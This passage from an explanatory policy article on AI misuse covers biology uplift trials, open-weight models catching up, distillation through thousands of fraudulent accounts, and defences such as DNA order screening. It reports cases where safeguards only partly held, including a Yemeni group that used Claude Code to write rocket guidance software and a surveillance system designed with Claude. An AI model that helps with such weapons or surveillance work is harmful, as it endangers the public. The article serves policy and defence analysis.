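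The models in Hong and colleagues' trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test safeguards and its low success rates cannot be the result of filtering.

#### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues measured whether a novice could get a correct answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether a novice could then make something work. The second task also takes practical skills, such as keeping a cell culture free of bacteria.

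The internet was also more useful in the laboratory, because textbooks and videos cover basic techniques well and leave a model less to add. The computer tests used hard questions that people could rarely answer by searching, and the internet group scored only 5%. The one exception was a test in which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, and there the AI group did slightly worse than the others.

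Both studies used models from around mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so their results are a weak guide to what people can do now. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance. Users have also had more practice, and newer models can work with tools for hours at a time.

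Better models will improve some parts of laboratory work more than others. Many participants failed at assembling DNA partly because the models gave them wrong sequences. A stronger model could correct that error, but it would help less with poor manual skill. By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

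### If open-weight models catch up within months

Even a perfect safeguard protects only the model it is on. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag at about four months overall. On those figures, a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download sometime between August and November 2026, and no developer could monitor or ban its users.

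These estimates measure ability on tests, and a model that matches another on a test may still be less reliable over a long operation. Criminals' behaviour suggests that this difference matters to them. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Others run a busy trade in stolen access, which they would have little reason to do if a free model served them equally well. But some users already combine Claude with models they run themselves. A contractor in Mali used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service, then ran the finished system on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down.

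The lag also depends partly on the restrictions. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of training their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect answers, reaching nearly three million exchanges a day at the peak. US security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese companies the same week. If the accusations are right, closing those accounts and filtering distillation requests would also slow the open-weight models.

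#### What a few months are worth

The usual reply to this objection is that defenders can use the delay, which is convincing in cybersecurity. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this purpose, and a patched flaw stays patched no matter which model comes out next. If developers restrict every new model in this way, defenders will always have tools several months ahead of what attackers can download.

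Even there, the delay helps only organisations that install the patches, and many install them late or never. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. Researchers can design a vaccine quickly, but they still have to test it, produce it and persuade people to take it, and they may not know which disease to prepare for. A head start of a few months also helps defenders less than it does in cybersecurity. A hacker with an old tool may fail against a newer defence, but someone who wants to make a known pathogen needs only a model good enough for that purpose. Once such a model is free to download, restrictions on better ones no longer prevent that attack.

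In biology, a delay is therefore useful mainly if governments use it to build other defences. It could also give open-weight developers time to adopt measures such as data filtering, though nobody can force all of them to.

#### Choosing another weapon

Attackers can switch to other methods of attack as well as to other models. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Terrorists' historical preference for cheap, reliable weapons over sophisticated ones supports this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

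In one case Anthropic reported, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. This case went further toward real-world harm than any published biology case, and it was in a field that OpenAI's and Anthropic's main capability thresholds do not cover.

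### Defences outside the model

Some defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. The most developed proposal is for companies that make synthetic DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer before shipping. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking the US government to make this compulsory, but Hindustan Times reports that Congress has not yet passed such a law.

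Screening orders can stop attackers from obtaining materials, and jailbreaking a model doesn't help them get around it. Screening should work best against copies of known pathogens, because a supplier can compare an order with a list. It may miss new designs, which might not resemble anything on the list and are the focus of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. It also does little if an attacker can find one supplier that doesn't screen, which is the argument for requiring it by law.

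The research organisation RAND recommends combining restrictions on access, checks on the ingredients of weapons, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. These measures are probably less likely to fail together than the safeguards inside a single AI product.

The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of a £165 million national programme, takes this approach. It aims to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Faster vaccine development would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if an AI-assisted attack never came. But the lab will depend on the AI companies for much of its funding and for access to their models, which could make it harder for the lab to criticise them. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme takes a similar approach by supporting vetted developers of tools for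 pandemic preparedness.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, assumes that some of these defences may fail. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen.

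Writing predictions down in advance is useful because many people will claim to have foreseen such an attack after it happens. The evidence needed to check the predictions may not exist. If the attacker used a model on a developer's computers, the developer may have records of the requests and of any safeguard that failed, but if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, investigators would have to find the computer it ran on.
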